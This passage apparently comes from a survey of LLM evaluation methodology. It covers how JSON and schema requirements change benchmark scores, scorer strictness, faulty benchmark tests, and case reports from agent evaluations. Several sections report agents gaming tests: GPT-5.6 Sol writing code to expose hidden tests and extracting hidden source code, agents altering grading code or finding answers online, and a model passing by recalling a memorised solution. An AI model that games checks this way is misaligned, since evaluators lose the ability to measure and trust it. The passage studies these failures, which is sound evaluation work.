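| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | – | 44.0% |

Haiku lost 8.0 points when the instructions became longer and another 28.2 when they required JSON. On the easier GSM8K problems, requiring JSON changed no model's accuracy by more than four points. Fan's explanation is that a model can also manage the format when it solves a problem comfortably, but near its limit it must do worse at one or the other.

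Haiku was limited mainly by the 2,048-token cap on its output, which 49% of its JSON responses hit. Fan reran the JSON condition with higher caps.

| Condition and token limit | Accuracy | Truncated responses |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step, 2,048 | 88.7% | 0% |
| JSON, 2,048 | 52.5% | 49% |
| JSON, 4,096 | 81.7% | 9% |
| JSON, 8,192 | 84.0% | 2% |

Most of the 36-point loss disappeared at 8,192 tokens, where Haiku's JSON score was higher than its 80.7% for detailed prose at the lower cap. The prose control therefore provides little evidence that JSON syntax itself harmed this model. Fan reports no parse failures, but the scorer would not have revealed the truncation, because it takes the last number in the response when it cannot read the answer field, and a truncated response usually contains a number.

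The GPT-4o-mini results are better evidence that requiring JSON lowers accuracy. The model scored 19.3 points lower in JSON than with the detailed prose prompt. None of its responses hit the cap, and raising the cap only moved its JSON accuracy from 34% to 36%.

Fan then varied the size of the schema, the description of the fields a response must contain. The smallest had only an answer field, the light one added a field for reasoning, and the medium one required an approach and a list of steps. These are separate runs, so the step-by-step scores differ slightly from those above.

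| Model | Step by step | Answer only | Light | Medium | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

No model's score fell by more than a point with the light schema. GPT-4o fell to 17.0% with the answer-only schema because it had no space to write out its working. The full schema differs from the light one in length, number of fields and nesting, so the experiment cannot show which of these differences lowered scores.

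The evidence that format requirements don't affect Sonnet is weaker than the tables suggest. When Fan later repeated the full-schema condition, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, while its results in the other conditions stayed the same. Fan attributes this to a change in how the provider served the model. That may be right, but accuracy fell only under the full schema, so the model that users were getting still showed a format effect.

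All these results come from the same 100 problems. Fan's published margins, such as 52.5% ± 2.5, cover variation between runs but not the choice of problems. Allowing for a different set of 100 problems, a 95% margin would be about ±10 points. Haiku's initial drop is much too large to be explained by the choice of problems, but the remaining 4.7-point gap at 8,192 tokens could be.

The evidence about stronger models is even weaker, and a loss of a few points is plausible but far from established. Opus 4.7 solved 128 of 133 problems (96.2%) from AIME, a mathematics competition, without JSON and 121 (91.0%) with it. It solved ten problems only without JSON and three only with it, a difference that chance could produce (p = 0.092). A 4.0-point drop on 198 graduate science questions was not significant either (p = 0.169). Pooling the two sets gives p = 0.024, but Fan chose that combination after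 seeing the results, and adding a third set of 500 questions raises p to 0.17.

### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

If a format interferes with reasoning, a model should do better when it finishes reasoning before it starts formatting its answer. Fan tested this with a two-phase prompt in which the model first solved the problem freely and then rewrote its solution as JSON.

| Model | Step by step | JSON throughout | JSON afterwards |
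|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 54.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6% | 37.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% |

The delay recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. But the two-phase prompt also used a much smaller schema, and small schemas caused little loss even without a delay. Some of the recovery may therefore come from having less JSON to write.

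*The Format Tax* ran a cleaner test because it used the same formats in both conditions. The model answered freely in one call and reformatted its answer in a second. Compared with a single formatted response, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened it in two. Switching on the models' hidden reasoning improved accuracy in 43 combinations and worsened it in 11, but did not restore the lost writing quality.

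On the science questions, Olmo 3.1 32B scored about eight points higher on its reformatted answers than on its original free answers. Reformatting alone cannot correct a wrong answer, so the second call must have changed some answers or put them in a form that the scorer could parse more easily.

*Constrained Decoding* (2026) avoids part of this difficulty by keeping the reasoning fixed. Six Qwen models reasoned freely about the last-letter task, then wrote their answers in JSON twice from the same reasoning, once with the format enforced and once without. Enforcement raised all six scores, by 1.1 to 2.7 points. At that stage it could only affect how a model reported its answer, and it seems to have prevented a few reporting errors.

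A separate call may be unnecessary if the schema puts reasoning first. In *Prove What You Can* (2026), each entry the model filled in for a logic problem began with a free-text reasoning field. Accuracy was within 0.1 points of that of ordinary step-by-step answers on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others.

Accuracy falls most when the interface leaves no room for reasoning. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to reply through a function call, in which the model fills in arguments for a piece of software, it wrote only the arguments, and its accuracy on the hard mathematics problems fell from 60% to 10%. In the API's JSON mode, where it could choose its own fields, it scored 51%.

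### No detectable effect in 43 of 48 scenarios

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, found much less harm. They had GPT-4o answer eight tasks, including GSM8K, last letters, financial questions and code, in plain text, JSON, XML and YAML. Every format had the same two parts, reasoning and an answer.

They treated the format and the wording of the instructions as two possible causes of a change in the answers. They varied the format first and then the instructions, keeping the other fixed each time. For each format, they ran a paired test under every version of the instructions and combined the results. If both causes had a significant effect, they ran a further test to check whether the two were linked. In 43 of 48 scenarios, the format had no detectable effect.

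The 48 scenarios are 24 comparisons (eight tasks in each of three formats), each counted at two significance thresholds. At the usual 5% threshold, two of the 24 showed an effect. JSON lowered accuracy on object tracking from 99.2% to 96.5%, and YAML raised accuracy on last letters from 94.0% to 97.7%. With 24 tests, chance would produce about one such result.

A statistical test can miss a real effect. On questions about running computer systems, GPT-4o's accuracy was 25.0% in plain text and 33.0% in JSON, but this eight-point difference was not significant (p = 0.179). Several other tasks were too easy to reveal much, with plain-text accuracy of 94% or more. The result is strong evidence that a simple two-part format did not greatly reduce GPT-4o's accuracy on those tasks. It does not contradict Fan's finding that GPT-4o lost nothing with a light schema and 14 points with the full one.

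A format requirement can also change a model's answers without changing its average score. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) had models answer questions with many equally good answers, such as "Name a tree", in prose and in structured formats. The structured formats made answers more predictable on average, although the change was significant for only six of the 44 models individually. A benchmark that gives credit for any valid answer would not detect this loss of variety.

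### When software writes the syntax

A demand for structure can also make a task easier. *HEPToolBench 1.2*, the particle-physics benchmark, compares two conditions. The model either writes commands in the software's strict syntax itself or fills in named fields, such as the particles and the beam energy, which ordinary code turns into commands. Each condition has 210 responses, one from each of 42 deployments (models as served through a particular route) to each of five requests.

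Passes rose from 21 to 159. The average score improved for 41 of the 42 deployments, and 11 of them went from passing none of the five requests to passing all five. The exception was Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, which produced no readable JSON for three of the five requests.

Structured responses are scored more leniently, which accounts for some of this gain. Only the native scorers fail a response for containing a code fence, the marks that set off a block of code in Markdown. *HEPToolBench 1.2* includes an audit under matching rules of 17 locally run deployments (85 responses in each condition).

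| Extraction rule | Native commands | Structured fields | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2 of 85 | 72 of 85 | 82 points |
| Both strict | 2 of 85 | 20 of 85 | 21 points |
| Both tolerant | 11 of 85 | 72 of 85 | 72 points |

The structured condition produced six to ten times as many passes as the native condition under either matching rule. Its lead in points still depends heavily on the rule, because most structured passes had extra text around the JSON. Nobody has repeated the audit on the hosted models, which produced most of the native passes.

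The developers also found that two native scorers enforced requirements that the prompts never stated. One required a particular name for the output folder, and the other required two bookkeeping lines. Failures of this kind are the benchmark's mistakes. After the developers removed these requirements and rescored every response, passes rose from 0 to 4 of 42 on the first task and stayed at 0 on the second. The ban on code fences raises a similar question, since some native prompts ruled out explanations but did not forbid fences.

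Of the 306 responses that failed across all eight native-syntax tasks, 302 contained an error of syntax, format or convention. The other four failed on physics alone. Many responses had both kinds of error. The number with faulty physics is 187 if every omission counts as a physics error, and 41 if only wrong statements count.

The structured prompts also listed the fields to fill in, which indicated what to include. The experiment did not separate that help from the effect of the format, so these results don't show that the models could do the physics and failed only on syntax. In a related system, moving four models from native commands to structured fields raised passes only from 2 to 8 of 61. Adding code that checked the fields against the values in the user's request raised them to 52.

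### How responses break a schema

A schema can contain many requirements besides valid JSON, and a single non-compliance rate doesn't show which ones a model failed to meet. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) classified 1,126 failures among 3,997 attempts by nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. The prompts stated the schema, but nothing enforced it while the models generated their output.

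| Main violation | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| JSON inside a code fence | 60.5% |
| Field longer than its limit | 23.4% |
| Identifier in the wrong pattern | 11.2% |
| Schema returned instead of data | 3.4% |
| Prose before the JSON | 0.8% |
| Value not on the permitted list | 0.7% |
| Other invalid JSON | 0.1% |

These shares mostly reflect one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which caused 878 of the failures and put all 475 of its first attempts inside a fence. Three other models had failure rates similar to one another, but for different reasons. GPT-4o failed 16.0% of attempts, mostly by returning the schema itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 15.7%, mostly by exceeding length limits, and GPT-4o-mini failed 13.6%, mostly through badly formed identifiers.

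Some violations have little to do with whether an answer is right. One model turned a street address into the identifier "888_7th_avenue", which failed because identifiers had to begin with a letter. Sonnet's overlong fields typically exceeded their limits by about 10 to 15%. When Verma checked the same 178 stored Sonnet responses against higher limits, failures fell from 28 to 10 solely because the scoring had changed.

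Only 48.0% of the fenced responses satisfied the schema once the fences were removed, and most of the rest had a field that was too long. Because fences hide these length violations, a prompt that reduces fencing can look harmful. When a prompt with examples reduced Haiku's fencing from 49.0% to 25.0% of attempts, recorded length violations rose from 14.4% to 22.7%. With the violations inside fences included, the rate was 37.8% before the change and 36.9% after, so the new prompt had mainly exposed violations that were already common.

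Verma did not check whether the content of the responses was correct, so the study explains why a strict scorer rejects responses but not how many of the rejected responses a semantic scorer should accept.

### Why the experiments disagree

Asking Claude Haiku 4.5 for JSON raised its mathematics score by about one point in *The Format Tax* but lowered it by 36 points in Fan's main experiment. *The Format Tax* used a schema with two fields, a limit of 8,192 tokens and problems of mixed difficulty, while Fan used a long nested schema, a limit of 2,048 tokens and only the hardest problems. When Fan used a light schema, Haiku scored 90.3%, slightly above its step-by-step result, so the two studies agree when their conditions are similar.

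The same differences help explain the wider dispute. Recent commercial models lose little or nothing when they have room to reason before answering and only a couple of fields to fill. Losses are more common in small open-weight models, on problems that need several steps, and under schemas that require a lot of extra writing. Classification can improve, because a format that lists the options rules out some mistakes. The physics benchmark differs from all of these because other software does part of the work in its structured condition.

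The studies still disagree about how enforcement affects scores. On average, it lowered them slightly in *The Format Tax*, was the main source of the loss in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, and raised them slightly in *Constrained Decoding*, where the models had already finished reasoning. The last result suggests that timing matters, but timing cannot explain why enforcement lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 25.3 points and Qwen3 8B's by only 1.2 on the same problems. The effect measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to the effect on another.

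## Case reports from evaluations of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a web browser or a command line and reading what they return until it submits a result. That result may be a repaired program, an edited spreadsheet or a travel plan with sources, so the output contract covers more than the form of one answer. It can specify which files the agent must deliver, what fields they contain, how the agent submits them and which tests they must pass, and a single violation can cause hours of otherwise good work to be scored as a failure.

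OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. The agent must make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions. If an equivalent function has another name, the import fails and the tests never run.

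### Files the scorer cannot read

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 77 everyday jobs, such as comparing products or planning a trip. The agent sees the schema for submitting its work only after doing the work, which should limit any harm that formatting does to its reasoning. A model judge scores each part of the result from 1 to 5. If the agent finishes but its output file is missing or breaks the required format, every part scores 0. If the run crashes or times out, the researchers discard it and run the job again.

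Format violations occurred in one of 308 runs from four high-scoring configurations (each a model plus the software that runs it) and in 33 of 462 runs from six low-cost ones. The published pass rates imply that the low-cost group passed 92 runs, or 19.9%. If the 33 invalid runs had passed as often as the group's other runs, the rate would have been about 21%. If all 33 had passed, it would have been 27%, still below the high-scoring group's 51%. Scoring invalid runs as zero therefore explains only a small part of the gap between the groups.

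*The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) presents OfficeEditBench, a benchmark of 170 tasks in which an agent must edit existing Office files without disturbing the rest of their contents. In the easy PowerPoint tasks, code first checks the structure of the edited presentation. If that check fails, the code cannot match objects in the new file to those in the old one, so it marks the later content checks as failed too. Wu and Wu count these failures in the score but describe the correctness of the content as unknown, because nothing has shown it to be wrong.

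Both benchmarks therefore penalise a broken file, but a reader may draw different conclusions from each penalty. A zero is a fair score for delivery if the user needs a file that other software can open, but it is not evidence that the agent's research was poor. Huang and colleagues make this distinction in their analysis of failures by attributing all the points lost on an invalid file to its format.

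A valid file is weak evidence that an agent completed its task. On OfficeEditBench's 50 hard tasks, three agents delivered readable files 92% to 100% of the time, but none of the 150 results met every requirement. Some failing grades on the other tasks were clearly justified. One agent reportedly replaced a formula for an average with a fixed number, which was correct at the time but would not update if the data changed.

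Other verdicts are doubtful. On one task, an agent failed for entering the exact value, 20.075477, because the reference was 20.0755 and the checker allowed almost no rounding. On another, a note gave the right figures and stated that they excluded cancelled flights, but failed because it lacked the exact phrase the checker required. Nobody has compared OfficeEditBench's verdicts with human ones, so the share of failed outputs that a user would accept is unknown.

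### Tests that reject working code

For programming tasks, the scorer usually runs tests that the agent cannot see. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced details that a correct solution did not need, such as the function name in the example above. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the task description.

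These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only tasks that the model often failed. The 35.5% amounts to 49 tasks, or about 10% of the benchmark's 500. That share could be higher if some of the 362 unaudited tasks have the same fault.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. Overly strict tests and unstated requirements were two of the four main problems. The 30% also includes tasks whose tests are too weak, so it overstates the share of tasks that reject correct work.

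Models can pass broken tasks. The best models pass 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, so even if they pass every sound task, they must also pass about a third of the broken ones. They may pass some of these by remembering the original solution. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's later history. When a task has a hidden requirement, an agent that solves the problem as described can therefore fail while one that remembers the original solution passes.

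### Tests that accept unfinished code

Automatic scoring can also be too lenient. In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI agents can do, compared tests with manual review. Its *Research Update* describes 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' developers an average of 1.3 hours each. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task, and its work passed the developers' own tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points).

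METR then read 15 of the submissions and judged that none were ready for a project to accept without substantial extra work. The table shows how often each problem occurred.

| Problem | Runs that failed the tests (11) | Runs that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
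| Formatting, style or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Strict scoring on short-answer benchmarks often requires more than a correct answer. These tests were instead more lenient than the projects' own standards, because they checked what the code does and ignored its documentation, formatting and test coverage. Three of the four passing submissions implemented the main function correctly, so the tests were a reasonable, though imperfect, measure of whether the agent could write working code, but a poor measure of whether anyone could use that code without further changes.

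METR estimated that the passing submissions needed another 26 minutes of human work on average. The estimate is rough because it covers only four submissions and METR's staff did not maintain the projects. Both projects also have unusually high standards, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

METR's later study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), addressed several of these weaknesses. Four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and 47 human-written ones that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one, and this time they accepted only 68% of the human-written ones.

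METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by that 68% baseline. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24.2 points below the automatic score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points below without it. The baseline matters because some rejections reflect differences in maintainers' taste, which also affect good human work. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would reject about half of the changes that passed the tests.

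METR does not interpret this as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. Better instructions might fix many of the problems with style and project standards. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

The maintainers mainly reviewed changes that had passed the tests, and METR assumed they would have rejected the rest. This procedure could lower the agents' scores but not raise them, and rechecking only failures has the opposite effect. To test the assumption, METR had maintainers review 31 failed changes covering 27 tasks. They found valid work on only one task, but with so few tasks, the true share with valid work could be as high as about 19%.

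OpenAI found faulty tests far more often, but it audited only tasks that o3 often failed. OpenAI also checked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while METR checked whether a particular failed change was good enough to accept. A change can fail an unfair test and still be bad, so the two results are compatible.

### Spurious and real failures

Scoring a model too low is more serious when an evaluation tests whether the model is dangerous. Suppose an agent finds a way into a protected computer but reports it in the wrong format. If evaluators conclude that the agent can't break in, they will understate the risk, because a user or a thief with a copy of the model could easily fix the format.

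In guidelines from 2024, METR proposed measuring what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work on its training, prompts and tools. An evaluator first improves the agent on a set of practice tasks, then runs it on separate test tasks and sorts the remaining failures.

| Type of failure | Examples | Treatment on the test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: an easy fix would work on almost any task | refusing, failing to follow simple formatting, a bug in the scoring code | fix and rerun, correct the slip and continue, or count as a success |
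| Real: there is no obvious fix | misunderstanding a difficult technical idea, losing track of earlier information | leave as a failure |
| Tradeoff: a fix for one task may cause problems on others | checking every step so carefully that the token budget runs out | treat as spurious, or try to fix on the practice tasks and leave what remains |

METR gives some practical signs of spurious failures that come from a model's habits. An attentive person with no special expertise should be able to spot and correct the mistake, and it should recur, mostly in the same direction. Always adding a comment before JSON output would meet these conditions, but varied errors in chemistry would not.

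Semantic scoring credits only an answer that is already in the response, but METR's procedure can also credit work that the agent never did. If an agent refuses a task, there is no answer to recover, so counting the run as a success assumes that the agent would have solved the task after a small fix. Rerunning the task tests that assumption.

METR's score is meant to measure what a model can do after somebody has made a reasonable effort to improve it, not what it can do unaided. Generous sorting of failures could still overstate what the improved model can do. Keeping the practice and test tasks separate offers some protection, because real failures on the test tasks still count even if an evaluator could have fixed them with more work. METR also warns about spurious successes, such as a bug that gives a wrong solution a high score.

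Evaluators may want a low score, for example if a high one would delay a model's release, and they could get one by dismissing successes as spurious. METR therefore recommends changing and rerunning a task after a suspicious success only if the code has a clear bug or a new human trial shows that the task has become easier.

These safeguards protect better against understating ability than against overstating it. The outside reviewer's main job is to check that each run counted as a failure should be, but nobody is required to do the same for runs that an evaluator patched and counted as successes. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way and described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

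### What the transcripts show

Sorting failures requires looking at what the agent did. A transcript, or log, records the instructions, the agent's messages and tool calls, and what the tools returned. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025. Each model attempted each of 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. In each task, it had to find a hidden string and enter it with a "submit" tool.

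One model refused the task in about 30% of its attempts. It typically typed its refusals into the submit tool, and the scoring code counted them as wrong guesses. A wrong guess did not end an attempt, so the model repeated its refusal for hundreds of messages. It called the submit tool about 60,000 times over 710 attempts. Its pass rate did not show this behavior, and UK AISI concluded that it could not tell whether the model was able to solve the tasks it had refused.

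Fixing the refusals might not have raised the score much. UK AISI examined ten tasks that no model had solved, and this model had barely used its main tools on seven of them. The other eight models also failed those seven, so refusals may not have been the only obstacle.

Three older models from the same developer called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the software was designed for a call in every message. Instead, they often summarised their progress, gave instructions to an imaginary user or declared the task impossible. METR's guidelines list several of these behaviours as spurious failures, but UK AISI did not test whether better prompts would have fixed them.

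UK AISI first read a small sample of failed attempts, then counted messages and tool calls and searched for set phrases across the full collection. It also had a language model label the messages in a smaller set of transcripts, but only spot-checked those labels, so they are less reliable than the counts.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects similar cases from several organisations. A scoring bug in one of METR's task suites understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce scientific results, overly narrow numerical limits understated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17%. Logs have also exposed inflated scores, for instance when agents found the answers online or altered the grading code.

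Their own case study uses τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles customer service for a simulated airline. Model judges used the logs and expected answers to assess whether each result should have passed, and the researchers then checked every task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. The main score estimates how often an agent would solve a task five times out of five. Averaged over 13 agents, this score was 20.8% on all the tasks and 40.0% without the faulty ones.

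These two averages imply a score of 1.6% on the 25 excluded tasks. Removing half of a benchmark will roughly double the average if agents almost never pass that half, so the size of the increase is not evidence that the tasks were faulty. The hand checks are better evidence, and another team had already found many of the same problems. But Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that almost every agent failed or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. This method is good at finding tests that reject correct work but could easily miss tests that accept bad work.

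Reading logs at scale usually requires model judges, which can make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues argue that finding a particular behaviour in a log is easier than completing the task, and they recommend checking the judge's labels against human labels on logs not used to write its instructions. They also recommend comparing how often a behaviour occurs in passing and failing runs. If agents cheat only in runs that fail, the cheating has not inflated their score.

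### Counting an agent that cheats

Sometimes everyone agrees on what the agent submitted and that it passed the tests, but not on whether the pass should count. METR (2026) faced this problem in June, when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent completes half the time.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

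| How METR counts detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same runs. A better parser could not narrow this range, because the disagreement is about which behaviour deserves credit. Each rule is also biased. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol could not have solved those tasks honestly, while counting it as success credits Sol with work it did not do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Even the 11.3-hour figure could be too high if METR missed some of the cheating.

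METR believes that the agent's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect the cheating rate too. It regards none of the three estimates as robust. METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research, but it based that judgement on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

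## How to report the tiers

METR published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, one for each way of counting its cheating. Most evaluations lead with a single figure, and researchers disagree about which tier it should come from.

### The dispute over the headline figure

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict score as its headline measure. The benchmark gives a model a formal set of premises, rules and conflicts. Depending on the task, the model must either identify which claims stand or add rules or preferences that make a particular claim win. The headline measure, complete-task success, gives credit only if the answer satisfies the whole output contract, and unreadable answers score zero.

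The argument for this approach is that a valid submission is part of the task. If a program will run the model's additions, a line it can't read is useless. The prompt for one of these tasks includes a warning that a single unreadable line will reduce the score to zero, so a model that writes one has failed to follow an explicit instruction. The scorer also allows unexpected solutions, because it runs the additions and checks the outcome. A solution passes if it works and is no more than twice as long as the shortest one known.

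Deveci and colleagues found that only 6 of 11,671 failed answers to the analysis tasks were right answers in the wrong layout, so a semantic tier would have changed almost nothing there. The count excludes tasks that ask for additions. Defending strict scoring this way on another benchmark requires a separate count. On IndiaFinBench, for example, Pall's judge overturned 93.9% of one model's strict failures.

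*ArgGYM* also includes a partial score, which readers could mistake for a semantic tier. On questions about which claims stand, Qwen3.5-27B had a partial score of 88.7 out of 100 but complete success on only 35.8% of questions. Most of the gap comes from answers that were right about some claims and wrong about others, which a semantic scorer would also fail.

*EuroLLM-22B* leaves minor formatting to instruction-following tests, such as IFEval, and keeps it from affecting other scores. This avoids counting the same fault several times. Under strict scoring, a model that ignores formats loses points on IFEval and again on mathematics and science benchmarks, so its average score is a weaker measure of its mathematics and science ability than it seems.

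Strict scores can also reward work that has little to do with the subject. In the linguistic reasoning contest that Sánchez and colleagues describe, 34 teams wrote pattern-based code to extract their models' answers, and the top three invested in parsers. The tally also includes 33 entries that tried having the model reason before it answered (the groups overlap). None of the top six teams kept this approach, because it used up time and the reasoning text made extraction harder.

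A semantic headline score relies on a grader that makes mistakes, and somebody has to decide which formatting differences are minor.

Pall argues that strict and judge-based figures measure different things, and that a reader who sees only one cannot separate ability from compliance with the format. This is the most defensible position, since the gap between the figures varies so much between models that neither figure predicts the other. If a leaderboard has room for only one number, the choice should depend on what the leaderboard is for.

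| Use of the score | Figure to put first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model for software that accepts one format | strict | a right answer that the software rejects is no help |
| Choosing a model for software that repairs bad output | strict, after repairs | users never meet the failures that the repairs fix |
| Comparing knowledge or reasoning | semantic, with a human-checked sample | format habits differ between models |
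| Testing whether a model is dangerous | adjudicated | an attacker can easily fix the format |
| Comparing models on a nearly solved benchmark | adjudicated | grader errors can outnumber real failures |

A company choosing a model should run its own parser on the responses if it can, because a benchmark's strict score may be misleading if the benchmark's parser is stricter or looser than the company's.

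### Published advice

Hasan and Lwowski recommend reporting a non-compliance rate and scores under at least two rules. The non-compliance rate measures how often the fallback runs, and the difference between the scores measures how much it affects the results. This takes little extra work, because the second score can use stored responses. They note that even a three-point shift is often as large as the gap between first and fifth place on a competitive benchmark.

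The two rules should differ in their parsers as well as their fallbacks. Otherwise, they can agree perfectly and both be wrong, for instance if both keep the first letter in a response that lists the options before choosing one.

Evaluators also need to define non-compliance. *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026) records format validity and readability separately. All 792 outputs in its main experiment had a valid format, but the parser could read a mathematical answer in only 789. The study kept every output in the denominator. A response can also break the format but contain a readable answer.

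Yang and Hou recommend reporting two layers. The execution layer covers how each response ended, how long it was, whether it gave an answer and whether the parser could read it. Evaluators establish these facts before any judge sees the responses. The scoring layer covers which scorer they used, which responses and what share of the failures they rechecked, and how they combined the judges' votes. Yang and Hou also advise keeping the scoring code's original score beside any later one. Their approach would show whether one model had received far more rechecks than another, which readers could not learn from the two scoring rules and non-compliance rate that Hasan and Lwowski recommend.

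The broadest guidance is *Best Practice* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It is written for outside organisations that run existing benchmarks. For grading, it recommends consistent criteria, human checks of the judge, and treating automation as a deliberate design choice. Using several judges or several sets of instructions is optional.

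For debugging, the International Network recommends starting with small runs, reading the transcripts of failures, sorting the problems into categories and deciding whether to rerun anything. Evaluators who revise their prompts or scoring should do so on questions they will not use for the final results, and record what they changed, why, and what effect it had. As a starting point, the Network suggests 2 to 5 questions for exploration, 70–80% of the benchmark for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.

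That split protects well against rules that favour a particular result, but it leaves small benchmarks with few questions for the final score. A benchmark of 400 questions would have about 100 left. At a failure rate of 5%, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, large enough to hide many differences between tiers. According to the guidance, the percentages are a rule of thumb, and the absolute number of tuning questions usually matters more. A team that is only revising its parser may need far fewer tuning questions.

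The guidance recommends reporting standard errors or intervals and keeping full logs of both the tested model and the judge, along with the model version, provider, code version and settings. It treats preregistration, in which researchers agree on their approach before collecting data, as best practice. But it does not cover the interpretation of results or call for a non-compliance rate, so an evaluator could follow it closely and still publish one score without saying how many responses the parser failed to read.

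The International Network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores to detect a faulty copy of a model. This check needs care because a large discrepancy may only mean that the developer used a different tier.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also drafted voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) introduces these practices, known as AI 800-2. NIST released the first public draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The International Network's document builds on that draft.

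Another document from NIST, AI 800-3, covers statistical uncertainty. It applies generalized linear mixed models, which can account for some questions being harder than others, to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. In many cases, this method gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than current techniques. More precise intervals do not correct a grader's bias, so evaluators still need to check its verdicts.

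### A reporting table

The table below combines this advice, using the invented set of 1,000 responses whose failure rates an earlier section worked out.

| Item | Count | Share of all 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the required format | 100 | 10.0% |
| No answer | 10 | 1.0% |
| Ambiguous | 15 | 1.5% |
| Strict failures | 120 | 12.0% |
| Semantic failures | 50 | 5.0% |
| Adjudicated failures | 41 | 4.1% |
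| Failures if all ambiguous responses pass, or all fail | 35 or 50 | 3.5% or 5.0% |
| Strict failures rechecked | 120 by the semantic scorer, 15 of them also by people | 12.0% |
| Strict failures overturned | 79 | 7.9% |
| Strict passes checked by people | 200, of which 2 were wrong | 20.0% |
| Adjudicated failures plus estimated wrong passes | about 50 | about 5.0% (plausible range 4.3–7.2%) |

The categories overlap, so the rows do not add up to 1,000. For example, responses with no answer also count as outside the required format and as failures under every tier. If some requests had timed out, the table would need a row for them.

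Every percentage has the same denominator, so a reader can compare any two rows directly. Comparison is harder when a paper mixes denominators. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell if a formal mathematical statement matches its intended meaning, counts unreadable outputs as failures in accuracy but leaves them out of precision, recall and F1. If a model gave 60 right answers and 40 unreadable ones, its accuracy would be 60% but its F1 would be 100%. *LeanReviewBench* states which measures exclude unreadable outputs, so a careful reader can allow for the difference.

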